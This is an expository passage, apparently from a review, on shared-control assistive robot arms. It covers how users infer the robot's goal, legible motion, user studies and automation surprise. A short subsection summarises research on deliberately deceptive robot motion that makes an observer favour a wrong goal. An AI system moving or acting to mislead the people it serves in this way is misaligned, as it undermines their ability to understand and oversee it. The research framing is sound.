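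Across 73 scenarios, a Bayesian model of this joint inference correlated at 0.91 with participants' judgements of desires and at 0.78 with their judgements of beliefs. These correlations measure how well the model predicted people's judgements, not how often those judgements were right. Participants' judgements of beliefs also changed more with small differences in the layout. A much simpler rule based on the direction of movement did about as well on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62). The researchers left out five further scenarios in which the student's path did not fit the assumption that he acted rationally.

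In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an agent and tries to reconstruct its reward function, the score the agent is trying to maximize. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour equally good. They proposed rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring the reward under which the observed behaviour most clearly outperforms the alternatives.

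Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that an agent's reward stays ambiguous even if the observer knows the agent's optimal behaviour perfectly. They show that if the agent's choices are partly random, in a way similar to the Boltzmann-rational model, the observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments.

That result relies on knowing how the agent makes its choices. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the task as inferring a reward from behaviour computed from that reward, so the inferred reward depends on how the observer thinks the behaviour was computed. An agent that always picks the best action for a reward R behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst action for −R. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that an observer therefore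 cannot infer what an agent wants from its behaviour without making assumptions about how rational the agent is.

In shared control, the user is the observer, the robot's belief takes the place of the reward, and the robot's rule for choosing an assistive action takes the place of the agent's rationality. Two of the lessons carry over. Several beliefs can fit one movement even if the user knows the rule exactly, as in the example of the cup, pen and tissue. If she doesn't know the rule, she can explain the same movement by changing her assumption about either the rule or the belief, as with the arm that heads for (1, 4).

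The proofs concern rewards, and the user is in a better position than they assume. Baker and colleagues' participants had to infer what the student wanted as well as what he believed, whereas an assistive robot is supposed to pursue only its user's goal. Engineers wrote the rule the robot follows and can explain it to her. She also may not need to know the robot's whole belief, because the most useful number in it is the probability of her own goal.

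Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the reward as fixed while evidence accumulates. A user trying to infer the robot's belief has a harder problem in this respect, because the belief can change with every command she gives. The motion she saw a second ago may reflect a belief the robot no longer holds.

Watching the robot in different situations also helps little here. A robot that minimizes squared distance heads for the same average point from anywhere on the table. If it minimized plain distance instead, the gripper's position would matter, but only slightly. With the gripper at (1, 2), a robot certain about the pen and a robot evenly split between the cup and the tissue would move in directions only about 4 degrees apart.

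### Motion that misleads

A designer can also choose a movement because it suggests the wrong goal. Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception, a subject she worked on with Rachel Holladay and Siddhartha Srinivasa. A deceptive path makes the observer favour a wrong goal as early as possible, but must still end at the true one.

The path around the bottles would serve this purpose on an empty table. If the gripper goes to (−1, 1) and then to the tissue, the observer gives the cup a probability of 0.95 at the turning point. She favours the cup until the gripper reaches (0, 2.5), nearly two thirds of the way along its path. The path is only 22 per cent longer than the straight line to the tissue.

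An assistive robot has no reason to deceive its user, but the example shows that she can read a goal from its path only if she is right about why the robot chose that path. The same bend to the left could come from a robot that is hiding its goal, avoiding something she has not noticed, or changing its inferred goal from the cup to the tissue.

### What the user can still work out

Users can still learn something from the robot's motion. If a robot acts on the goal it considers most likely with a fixed share of control, the paths to different objects eventually diverge, so the user can tell which goal it has inferred, but not how confident it is.

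With an averaging robot, the paths diverge only if the belief changes. If the user lets go and the software keeps the belief fixed, she can watch the arm move all the way to the average point without learning how the robot divided the probabilities.

A user of shared control also has an advantage over the viewers in most legibility experiments, because she knows which object she wants. She only has to notice whether the robot's goal differs from her own, rather than identify it from scratch. If she knows from experience that the robot is usually right, she can start by assuming it is.

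The same assumption makes her slower to notice a mistake. Suppose the robot infers her goal correctly nine times out of ten, and she has let go of the joystick because she wants the tissue. The robot has inferred the cup instead and heads straight for it. A quarter of the way there, its movement favours the cup by about 2.2 to 1. But she started at 9 to 1 in favour of the tissue, so she should still be 80 per cent sure that the robot has understood her. She reaches even odds only when the gripper is halfway to the cup. Knowing her own goal helps her most when the robot is right, and she would need more evidence than a neutral observer to recognise that it is wrong.

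She can also test the robot by pushing it and watching how it responds. When the cup and the tissue are equally likely, one step towards the tissue raises the tissue's probability to 0.68, and an averaging robot then heads for (0.36, 4) instead of (0, 4). A robot certain of the pen keeps heading for (0, 4), so a push can distinguish beliefs that produced the same motion before it. A push can also reveal confidence in a wrong goal. One push towards the tissue would change the inferred goal of a robot that gave the cup a probability of 51 per cent, but not of one that gave it 99 per cent.

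Such a test takes effort and changes the belief it is meant to measure. It is least useful when the robot is already right. If a robot that acts on its leading goal has inferred that the user wants the tissue, a push towards the tissue produces no visible change, however confident the robot is. To find out how confident it is, the user would have to push towards the cup, which she doesn't want, and risk making the robot infer the wrong goal.

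The remaining possibility is to design motion that distinguishes between the goals. Liu and colleagues' robot favours actions that fit the inferred goal much better than the closest alternative, and most participants in their simulation could name the inferred goal halfway through the movement. This deals with the ambiguity between two neighbouring objects. But the assistive action depends only on which goal the robot considers most likely, so it does not show how confident the robot is. Liu and colleagues also say it remains open how well the method would work with many candidate goals, in cluttered scenes, or with objects along the same line of approach.

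A path contains far more numbers than a single velocity, so a designer could in principle make the motion convey more of the robot's belief. For example, the arm might slow down when the robot's confidence is low. The user would then have to know what the slowing meant and distinguish it from slowing caused by blending. Brooks and Szafir note that blending already slows the robot when the user lets go or pushes against it.

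## When the user must guess whether to correct the robot

At each moment, the user of an assistive arm can keep steering, correct the robot, or release the joystick and let it finish. The best choice depends on whether the robot has inferred the right goal, which its motion may not show. Belsare and colleagues point out that when a robot gives no feedback, its user has to guess whether it needs correction.

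### When letting go is worth the risk

A small calculation shows what the guess depends on. It is only an illustration, since nobody works out probabilities with a hand on the joystick. Suppose that steering on costs the user c in effort, whether or not the robot is right. Releasing costs her nothing if the robot is right. If it is wrong, releasing costs her L, because she has to notice the mistake, take hold again and bring the gripper back. If she gives the robot a probability p of being right, releasing costs her (1 − p) · L on average. That is less than the cost of steering on when

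p > 1 − c/L

If c is 1 and L is 10, the user should release when p is above 0.9. In the earlier example, an observer gave the tissue a probability of 0.69 on the straight path and 0.95 on the exaggerated one. Her average loss from releasing would be 3.1 on the straight path, so she keeps steering, and about 0.5 on the exaggerated path, so she releases.

The bar depends on the user and the objects. For someone who finds each hand movement hard, c might be 3, and the bar would fall to 0.7. If the cup were full of hot coffee and the penalty for a mistake were 100, the bar for a user with c = 1 would rise to 0.99, and even the exaggerated path would not justify letting go.

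Her confidence also depends on her experience with the robot. The figure of 0.69 assumes that she starts with no idea which object the robot has inferred. If she knows that it is right four times out of five, the same straight path raises her confidence to just under 0.9. If she knows that it is right nine times out of ten, her confidence reaches 0.95 and she can let go, although the motion is no clearer.

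To include corrections, suppose that continuing to steer against a mistaken robot adds a penalty of 5, because the user has to counteract its input all the way, and that a deliberate correction carries a penalty of 3 and always works. She should then correct the robot when p is below 0.6, keep steering between 0.6 and 0.8, and release control above 0.8. A user who cannot read the robot's motion tends to stay in the middle range. She is not sure enough to release control and has too little reason to correct the robot, so she keeps steering when one of the other two choices would have taken less work.

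The rule leaves out a good deal. The user can take back control after releasing it, so if she keeps watching she may catch a mistake with little effort, though watching still takes attention. Steering also takes less effort as the gripper nears its goal. When c has fallen to 0.2, the bar is 0.98, so clear evidence that arrives late helps her little. The rule treats the robot as either right or wrong, but a robot that averages over its candidate goals may stop between them. It also ignores what she learns by acting. Habibian and colleagues note that people get feedback from their own interventions, especially when the robot adapts after each one and they can see how it interpreted them.

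### What forces a guess

Several conditions can keep the user from knowing whether the robot is right:

- The goals lie in similar directions, so the efficient path fits more than one of them. In the screen task of Liu and colleagues, participants with ordinary assistance said halfway through that the robot had understood them in only 38 of 100 trials.
- The movement has just begun, so even paths that will look different later have not yet diverged. This is also when letting go would save the most work.
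- The robot is still undecided. There is no settled inference for the user to read, but the arm may move as steadily as if there were one.
- The arm makes a detour. She may not know about the joint limit or safety margin that caused it, and the detour can look like a reach for another object.
- The robot contributes strongly. When the arm departs from her command, it may be correcting her aim at the right object or heading for the wrong one.
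- Her attention is divided. She may look up after the most informative part of the movement has passed.
- She wants something that the robot does not consider. The arm still heads somewhere plausible, and nothing in its motion shows that her goal is missing from the list.

*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes a shared-control system for robot navigation that helps little in open space and more when a collision is near or the robot is about to reach its predicted goal. In a simulated test, participants said that the system sometimes overrode their commands, and 2.7 per cent of trials ended unfinished. When the robot resists a driver's commands near an obstacle, she cannot easily tell whether it is avoiding a collision or has predicted the wrong goal.

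Under the last condition, the spoon is missing from the robot's list and no correction can add it, so she has to steer all the way herself, or switch the assistance off if the system allows it.

In many situations the user does not have to guess. The objects may be far enough apart for the robot's direct path to show which one it is heading for, or the robot may not infer a goal at all. She can also let go without knowing the robot's goal if a mistake would be less trouble than steering, as when the robot might hand her the wrong one of two similar pens. The bar for letting go is then below zero.

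A mistaken inference does no harm while the same movement serves both goals. The user could release the joystick at the start, watch the arm, and take hold again if it turned towards the cup. This postpones her decision until the paths to the two goals diverge, and she still has to watch for that moment.

### How people steer when they can see the belief

Users have to guess much less when the robot displays its belief. In two studies published in 2024, Hoegerman and colleagues tested how this display changes people's input by running the same learning algorithm with and without it.

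In the first study, 25 online participants viewed an animated robot arm and three coloured objects from above, and had to get the arm to a green square. After watching the start of its movement, they either chose an input to guide it or let it continue. Each person saw five layouts twice, once with the probability the robot assigned to each object shown on the screen and once without. People were significantly more likely to let the robot continue when they could see the probabilities (p < 0.005).

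In the second study, 10 people used a gamepad to bring a real arm to a green cube. The arm used hindsight optimization, which acts on the whole belief. Each person tried three layouts, again with and without the display. They gave significantly less input with the display (p < 0.005) and strongly preferred it. The significance test for input treated the 30 pairs of trials as independent, although each person supplied three of them, so the result is less certain than the p-value indicates.

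Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that informed users are more likely to release when the robot is right and to intervene when it is wrong. The data support the first half fairly well. In both studies, people gave less input when they could see the robot's belief, and the simplest explanation is that they stopped once they saw that the belief was right. But the researchers did not report results separately for moments when the belief was right, so even this half is inferred from overall input.

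The second half has no direct support. Suppose that people without a display give 10 units of input per task, and that the robot is right in 80 per cent of tasks. If the display cuts their input to 5 when the robot is right and raises it to 15 when the robot is wrong, the average falls to 7. The average could also fall to 7 if the display made everyone push less, even when the robot is heading for the wrong object, so we can't use total input to tell careful users from complacent ones.

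To test whether seeing the robot's inference helps people decide when to correct it, experimenters could choose in advance when the robot will be wrong and compare people's corrections with and without a display of the inference. Dragan and Srinivasa controlled whether the robot was right in their 2012 study, but they did not vary whether people could see its inference.

More recent work has not filled this gap. In 2026, Belsare and colleagues found that when users received feedback, the robot's inferred goal matched theirs more of the time and switched less often. This is consistent with people correcting mistakes sooner, but the researchers counted switches in the inferred goal as corrections, and a user who steers more clearly from the start will also cause fewer switches. Liu and colleagues found that people steered less when the arm's motion showed the inferred goal, but did not directly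 test cases in which the robot was confident and wrong.

### Treating a still joystick as agreement

If people behave differently when they can see the belief, the robot should interpret their input differently too. This is why Hoegerman and colleagues weight the user's effort by the belief on the display. For a user who wants goal g, a command then has this cost:

cost = distance left after the command − distance left before it + b(g) · size of the command

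The last term penalises effort more heavily the more the robot already favours g, so a still joystick should count as confirmation.

Whether it does so depends on the denominator of the full Boltzmann formula, which Hoegerman and colleagues drop to keep the calculation manageable. In the earlier example of the cup and the tissue, suppose the gripper is at the start, β is 5, and the display gives the tissue 90 per cent. The user can stay still or push one unit towards either object.

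| What the user does | New probability of tissue, full formula | New probability of tissue, shortened formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stays still | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| Pushes towards the tissue | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Pushes towards the cup | 0.75 | 0.07 |

With the full formula, a lack of input from the user is strong evidence for the leading goal and can turn a weak guess into near certainty. If the probability that the goal is the tissue starts at 55 per cent and the gripper stays where it is, three updates without input raise it to 66, then 90, then 99.7 per cent.

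With the shortened formula, staying still carries no penalty whatever the user wants, so the belief does not change. Releasing the joystick then works as confirmation only through arbitration, because the robot's share of control grows while the joystick is still. The formula also gives a user who wants the tissue no reason to push towards it when the robot already favours it, so a needless push counts as evidence for the cup. The exact figures depend on how the designer scales effort against distance, but a user who keeps pushing the joystick to be safe could undo a correct inference.

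In the third study, 12 people used a gamepad to do three kitchen tasks with a robot arm. They took salt or pepper to a plate and put it back, took a can of soda to a mug and put it back, and placed a spoon or fork beside the plate. Each person did every task with three systems: the older algorithm without a display, the older algorithm with a display, and the new rule with a display.

People gave significantly less input with the new method in all three tasks, and they rated it significantly higher for control, assistance, prediction and adaptation. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the new way of interpreting a lack of input was responsible. The paper reports one test of input per task and doesn't specify which of the two older systems was the comparison. Only a comparison with the older algorithm plus display would separate the effect of the new interpretation from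 that of the display. The new method also raises the robot's share of control while the joystick is still, which could reduce input without better inference.

### What silence can mean

A user may stop steering because she agrees with the robot. She may also stop because she is tired, talking to someone, or so used to the robot being right that she no longer checks. In the last case, her lack of input gives the robot no new evidence about her goal.

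A modest chance of distraction weakens the evidence considerably. In the full formula above, stillness was about 39 times as likely if the user wanted the tissue as if she wanted the cup. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that she is not paying attention and will stay still whatever the display shows. Stillness is then only about twice as likely if she wants the tissue, and the probability that she wants it rises from 0.90 to 0.95 instead of 0.997. The software should also not count every moment of a long pause as new evidence, because a single phone call could then count as hundreds of confirmations.

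People's willingness to correct a robot also depends on how well it has been doing. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm to a different hole whenever they chose. Each supervised 64 placements. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in either 25 or 75 per cent of them, and its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections, although it followed a script.

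Wang and colleagues found that people tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and give unnecessary ones to the competent robot (p = 0.017). They had expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes, and to interfere needlessly with the incompetent one. Fatigue may partly explain the withheld corrections, since the incompetent robot needed 48 corrections and the competent one only 16. People may also have stopped expecting the incompetent robot to improve. A robot that treated a lack of correction as approval would therefore misjudge its performance most when it was performing worst.

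The participants in that study knew the right hole, could see the robot's mistakes, and were not sharing control through a joystick, so the result applies only indirectly to an assistive arm. But it shows that silence can be misleading even when people know exactly what the robot should do.

A push can also mislead the robot. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) points out that people with motor impairments are more likely to give a command other than the one they intended. An accidental push after someone has let go could look like a correction, particularly to software designed on the assumption that a satisfied user gives no input.

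Researchers who train robots from human interventions face a similar problem. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) argues that methods based on avoiding interventions assume that people's interventions are informative enough to identify a single desired behaviour. But several behaviours may avoid intervention equally well, and some may not complete the task. The paper proposes methods that learn from interventions without that assumption.

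A robot can instead try to learn when a person tends to intervene. *MILE* (2025) builds a model of this and tests it on people who could take over from a robot at any time. Without instructions on how often to do so, they intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The model predicted interventions better than both a rule that always predicted none and a neural network trained on earlier rounds. A robot with such a model could give little weight to a lack of intervention from someone who rarely intervenes.

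### Automation surprises

Pilots had similar difficulties decades ago, when airliners acquired automated systems that could fly much of a route. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use the term "automation surprise" for a situation in which the crew does not expect what the automation does or fails to do. It begins when the crew is wrong about what the system is set to do. The crew usually discovers the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be too little time to recover.

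The user whose robot arm is heading for the cup discovers the mistake in the same way. The pilots had displays of the system's state, but Woods and Sarter found that crews generally did not notice the gap from those displays. An assistive robot that displays its belief might therefore still surprise a user who is looking elsewhere or doesn't understand the display.

Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three conditions can occur when a user lets go of the joystick. The arm continues without new commands, the user may not know the rule that governs it, and she can see only its motion.

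Even trained operators can have such gaps. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) had 20 airline pilots each fly an hour-long scenario in a Boeing 737 trainer. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training for it. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

Before take-off, the researchers asked the 20 pilots how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottles, which control engine thrust, switched on. At that speed, if a pilot only pulls the throttles back, the autothrottles will push them forward again. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottles, and only three of those realised their omission when asked about it directly. The pilots were describing a procedure, not aborting a real take-off, so the study measured their understanding rather than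 how often such errors happen in flight.

Sarter and Woods call this a problem of mode awareness, which means knowing which mode the system is in and how it will behave in that mode. Misjudging the mode is often called mode confusion. A joystick can cause it too, because letting go has different effects on different arms. An arm may take over at full speed, slow down or gradually stop helping. A user might see that the robot has inferred she wants the tissue and still be wrong about what it will do when she lets go.

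The autothrottles also illustrate a problem with corrections. A user may pull the arm away from the cup and assume that she has changed the robot's belief about her goal, when she has only moved the gripper. If that belief still favours the cup, the arm will go back to it as soon as she lets go. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) proposes that interfaces show how the current action is being controlled (for example, whether the robot is acting alone or waiting for approval) and how a new input would affect the robot's plan. It argues that this could reduce mode confusion.

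### Wanting to stay in control

Some users may keep steering even when they know that the robot is right. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) examines people's feeling that their own actions cause what happens. In the study, 24 participants used a joystick to bring a seven-jointed robot arm to an object. The robot was given the target object in advance and helped by heading straight for it, so it never made a wrong inference. The arm moved only while the participant used the joystick.

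Each person completed trials in which the robot's share of control was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. After each trial, they rated statements about, for example, whether they had felt in control of the arm's movement. Their sense of agency fell as the robot's share rose, mostly in the middle of the range. The arm's path also became shorter, so performance improved as agency fell. In some trials with a high robot share, the path was nearly direct and the agency score was still above neutral.

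Collier and colleagues also measured the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual motion. Users tended to have a lower sense of agency when the angle was larger. The researchers had expected this from the theory that people feel in control when an action's outcome matches their intention. They suggest that a robot could monitor this angle while it helps. If the user in the cup and tissue example pushes towards the tissue and the robot pushes towards the cup, the angle is 11 degrees when the robot's share is 0.4 and 23 degrees when it is 0.8. A user may therefore notice a mistake partly as a loss of control, but she would feel the same loss if the robot were correcting her aim at the right object.

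In the release rule, valuing the feeling of control lowers the user's net cost of steering, c. If the effort of steering counts as 1 and the feeling of control is worth 0.8 to her, c falls to 0.2, and the threshold for release rises from 0.9 to 0.98. If she values control more than she minds the effort, she should never release, however clearly the robot shows that it has understood her. Continued steering therefore does not always mean that communication has failed.

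The study's participants came from a general recruitment pool, and Collier and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply directly to disabled people, who may experience agency differently. They cite an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which full autonomy took significantly less effort but average satisfaction was higher with manual control.

In the second part of Collier and colleagues' study, participants could set the robot's share of control with a dial at any time. The dial started at 50 per cent, and in 54 per cent of the 192 trials the average setting was at or near that value. In two thirds of trials, participants did not touch the dial during the task. Collier and colleagues suspect that many found it too demanding to adjust the dial while steering, though they may also have been satisfied with the setting.

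## Making the assistance itself show the inferred goal

Dragan and Srinivasa worked out in 2013 how a robot could make its own goal clear. That year they also listed legible behaviour among the challenges for a robot that shares control with a user. In 2026, Liu and colleagues built an assistive arm that moves legibly to show which goal it has inferred for its user.

Liu and colleagues use the inferred goal where a planner for legible motion would use the robot's own. The inferred goal may be wrong or may change during the movement, so the robot can clearly indicate the wrong goal. The user is also steering while she watches, and her next command may take the arm off any planned path. The robot therefore chooses one small movement at a time instead of planning a whole exaggerated path. Liu and colleagues prefer showing the goal through motion to using a display, which would need extra hardware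 and divide the user's attention.

### Scoring a single movement

The software treats each movement the robot could make as if it were a command from the user. It then uses the Boltzmann-rational model to calculate how likely she would be to give that command if she wanted the inferred goal g\*, and how likely if she wanted each of the other candidates. The legibility of a movement a from position x is

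L(a) = log P(a | x, g\*) − log max P(a | x, h)

where the maximum runs over every candidate h except g\*. The second term therefore comes from the most confusable alternative. A score near zero means that the movement fits both goals about equally well, and a negative score means that it fits the alternative better.

The robot also has to get to the object, so the software weighs legibility against progress:

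assistive action = the a that maximises λ · L(a) − ‖g\* − x′‖

Here x′ is the position after the movement, and λ sets how much legibility counts. With λ at zero, the robot gives ordinary assistance.

The formula becomes simpler when there are only two candidates. The model's penalty for effort is the same for both goals and cancels out, which leaves only distances. If w stands for λ times the rationality β, the robot maximises

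w · (distance left to the other object) − (1 + w) · (distance left to the inferred goal)

In effect, the inferred goal attracts the arm and the other object repels it. Suppose again that the gripper is at (0, 0), the cup at (−1, 4) and the tissue at (1, 4), and the robot has inferred that the user wants the tissue. With ordinary assistance, the robot's command points 14 degrees to the right of straight ahead. It points 37 degrees to the right when w is 1, and 70 degrees when w is 5. Liu and colleagues limit how far the arm can veer by considering only directions within a cone around the direct line to the goal.

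Unlike the 2013 path planner, this rule needs no limit to keep the path from becoming arbitrarily strange. However large w is, the score is highest at the inferred goal, and a small step straight towards that goal always raises the score, so a robot moving without user input would eventually reach it.

### Using the share of control to signal confidence

The legibility score takes no account of the robot's confidence, so Liu and colleagues use the robot's share of control to signal it. While the user steered in their simulation, that share was

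α = 0.4 + 0.4 · (confidence − 0.6)/0.4 · (800 − distance)/700

with distance in pixels and each fraction kept between 0 and 1.

The distance term makes the signal weakest at the beginning. The nearer object in the simulation was 550 pixels from the start, where even a completely certain robot had only 54 per cent of the control. Halfway there it had 70 per cent. Liu and colleagues argue that telling the goals apart matters most near the goal, but a user who understands the robot early can let go early, which is why the older score for whole paths gave early moments more weight.

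If the robot's confidence stays near 50 per cent, the inferred goal may switch back and forth. With w at 1, each switch between the tissue and the cup would swing the robot's command through 74 degrees, compared with 28 degrees under ordinary assistance. The user might correctly infer that the robot was uncertain about the goal, or might think the arm was faulty.

### The simulation study

In the screen task, the 20 participants steered the dot from (100, 300) towards an object at (650, 290) or one at (680, 310). From the start, the first object is arctan(10/550), or 1.04 degrees, to one side of the horizontal, and the second is arctan(10/580), or 0.99 degrees, to the other, so the directions to the two objects differ by about 2 degrees. Halfway along the straight path to the nearer object, they still differ by only about 4 degrees.

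Legible assistance widens this gap. If β were 1 and the cone were wide enough, the robot's starting commands for the two objects would be 22 degrees apart with λ at 5, and 41 degrees apart with λ at 10.

Besides the five trials with ordinary assistance, each participant did five at each of these two legibility settings, in random order, and answered the same two questions halfway through. Participants then did one more trial with each of the three kinds of assistance and rated it from 1 to 10.

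| Measure | Ordinary assistance | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Both legible settings did significantly better than ordinary assistance on the two midpoint questions, and they did not differ significantly from each other. People also steered significantly less with legible assistance. Liu and colleagues reported a reduction of 47 per cent.

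Stronger legibility made the robot's motion more intuitive on average but did not improve collaboration. Some participants found the robot too assertive at λ = 10 and preferred the milder setting, although it made the motion slightly less clear.

One possible reason is that legible assistance makes the arm depart from the user's command even when the robot has inferred her goal correctly. Suppose she pushes straight towards the tissue and the robot has inferred that the tissue is her goal. With ordinary assistance, the arm moves exactly where she pushes. With w at 1, it moves 9 degrees to the right of her command if the robot's share is 0.4, and 18 degrees if its share is 0.8. Collier and colleagues found that people felt less in control when the arm's motion departed further from their command.

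### The study on a real arm

Fifteen participants then used a games controller to guide a six-jointed arm to one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Each did five trials with ordinary assistance and five with legible assistance, in random order, and rated every trial.

Average ratings rose from 5.08 to 8.25 for intuitiveness and from 5.28 to 8.17 for collaboration (p = 0.003 for both). Control effort fell by 27 per cent (p = 0.004). Average task time rose by 12 per cent, from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds (p < 0.001), because the arm no longer took the shortest path.

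Total effort may have fallen by less than 27 per cent. In the simulation, Liu and colleagues defined effort as the average size of the user's input at each moment. If they used the same definition for the arm, the longer trials offset some of the reduction, and multiplying average effort by average duration gives a fall of about 18 per cent in total input. That could still be well worth an extra second for someone who finds each hand movement hard.

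The ratings for intuitiveness and collaboration were also closely correlated (r = 0.93), and Liu and colleagues conclude that feeling understood is the main driver of good collaboration. But participants gave both ratings after the same trial, and both rose with legible assistance, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

This study used only one legibility setting, λ = 1, so it cannot show at what point people would find a real arm too assertive. This value can't be compared directly with those used on the screen, because λ trades legibility against distance and its effect therefore depends on the unit of distance. The researchers did not stop the arm to ask participants which goal it had inferred, since doing so could have been unsafe. The evidence that people could name the inferred goal therefore comes only from the screen.

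### What the correct answers show

Participants in the simulation knew which object they wanted. Whenever the robot had inferred that object correctly, they could answer the second midpoint question by naming their own goal, without reading anything from the robot's motion.

The scores suggest that this was possible in most or all of the legible trials. If the robot is always right, the percentages for the two questions will be equal, because people who think it has understood them will name their own goal and be correct, while people who think it hasn't will name the other object and be wrong. With legible assistance the percentages were equal at both settings, 96 per cent at one and 99 per cent at the other. With ordinary assistance they differed, at 38 and 54 per cent, so either the robot was wrong in at least 16 of the 100 trials or people's two answers did not always agree. Liu and colleagues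 do not report how often the robot was right.

People could also have named their own goal with ordinary assistance, but in most of those trials they said the robot had not understood them. Legible motion therefore changed what they thought about the robot, and when its inference was right, they had good reason to trust it. The study doesn't show whether they would have recognised a wrong inference.

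It also doesn't show whether people could sense the robot's confidence, because nobody asked them to judge it. The signal would often be slight, and users would have to notice it while steering. Suppose the dot is halfway along the straight path to the nearer object, β is 1 and λ is 5. If the user pushes straight at the object, the dot moves about 7 degrees away from her command when the robot's confidence is 60 per cent or less, and 13 degrees away when the robot is certain.

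Both studies used only two candidate goals. Suppose the robot also considers a spoon at (3, 4) and has inferred the tissue, which now lies between the cup and the spoon. The legibility term shifts the robot's command left, away from the spoon, until the tissue is as easily confused with the cup as with the spoon. The command still points 11 degrees to the right, only 3 degrees from the direct line to the tissue, so the term barely helps. If the cup stood directly in front of the tissue, both would lie in the same direction and the term would give the robot no reason to turn aside.

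If the spoon is on the table but missing from the robot's list, a robot with w at 1 will point exactly at the spoon to show that it has inferred the tissue. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) treats identifying the likely goals in a scene as a separate problem that a system must solve before it can infer the user's goal or help with it. In Liu and colleagues' studies, the experimenters solved this problem in advance by supplying the two goals.

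### When the robot is confident and wrong

Liu and colleagues warn that when the robot is confident about the wrong goal, legible assistance could make the mistake more noticeable and harder for the user to ignore. They did not test this case.

Suppose the user pushes towards the tissue, but the robot has inferred that she wants the cup, and its share of control is 0.4. With ordinary assistance, the sideways components of the two commands largely cancel, and the arm moves 3 degrees to the right of straight ahead. She could easily take this for weak help in reaching the tissue. With w at 1, the robot's command points 37 degrees to the left and the arm moves 6 degrees to the left, so she can see much sooner that something is wrong.

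But legible assistance also means she has to correct more. To keep the arm on course for the tissue, she would have to push 45 degrees to the right, compared with 32 degrees with ordinary assistance. If she and the robot have the same top speed, she can hold that course until the robot's share reaches 68 per cent with ordinary assistance, but only until 56 per cent with legible assistance. Beyond that limit, she can't keep the arm on course by steering and has to change the robot's belief. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the robot's share could reach 80 per cent.

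Correcting a robot's wrong inference about the goal can take a while. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) finds that the hindsight optimization system of Javdani and colleagues acts as an integrator, adding up past inputs. As a result, there is no limit on how long the robot may lag behind when the user tries to switch to another goal. In the earlier example, the first push towards the tissue multiplied the odds in its favour by 2.1. If the robot gives the cup a probability of 99 per cent, the user needs about six equally informative pushes to bring the odds back to even. At 99.99 per cent, she needs about twelve. Liu and colleagues' robot uses the same Bayesian update, so clear motion would help her see the mistake but would not make the robot's belief change any faster.

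A robot can also take away the commands the user needs. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020), what the joystick does depends on the robot's belief about the user's goal. While the robot is unsure, the joystick selects a goal. Once the robot is confident, the joystick adjusts how the arm approaches that goal. The researchers simulated users who moved towards one coffee cup and then tried to switch to another. The longer these users had steered towards the first cup, the less able they were to switch, because no joystick input led to the second cup any more. Adding a training term that kept such inputs available solved the problem in simulation.

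The drop in effort on the real arm doesn't show how users would fare when the robot infers the wrong goal. People may have steered less because they saw that the robot had inferred their goal correctly, or because an assertive robot left them less to do.

### Exaggeration that teaches people how to steer

An assistive robot can also exaggerate to show its user how to give clearer commands. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, call the robot's mapping from joystick inputs to tasks a convention. For example, the user might have to point the joystick at the object she wants, or push up for a notepad and down for a marker. An inexperienced user has to learn the convention by trial and error.

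Their robot first infers the most likely task. It then makes the movement that would most raise the probability of that task if the user had commanded it. This movement may be worse than the best way of completing the task by at most a set amount ε. With two candidate tasks and the same model of the user, this method ranks movements in the same order as the legibility score that Liu and colleagues introduced four years later. Liu and colleagues describe their work as the first to bring legibility into shared autonomy. Using legibility to show the robot's inference is new, but the earlier robot already exaggerated its assistance in much the same way.

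Jonnavittula and Losey tested the method with 27 people and a six-jointed arm. Each person used one of three versions: ordinary assistance, ordinary assistance with written advice from online workers, or exaggerated assistance. They had to reach for a soup can or a notepad in three layouts, each with the objects closer together than the last. A person succeeded if they completed the right task with fewer joystick inputs than the average participant. Exaggerated assistance led to a significantly higher success rate than ordinary assistance in all three layouts. Its success rate was also significantly higher than that of written advice in the two harder layouts.

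The researchers then moved the objects to a new position and switched the assistance off. If people had learned to exaggerate their own commands, the robot's confidence in their goal should have been higher than before the training. It rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points in all three groups. The researchers suggest that people saw no need to exaggerate when the robot was only following their commands. Alternatively, people with the exaggerating robot may have seen that it had understood them and so used fewer inputs, as Liu and colleagues' participants did, and learned little about the convention.

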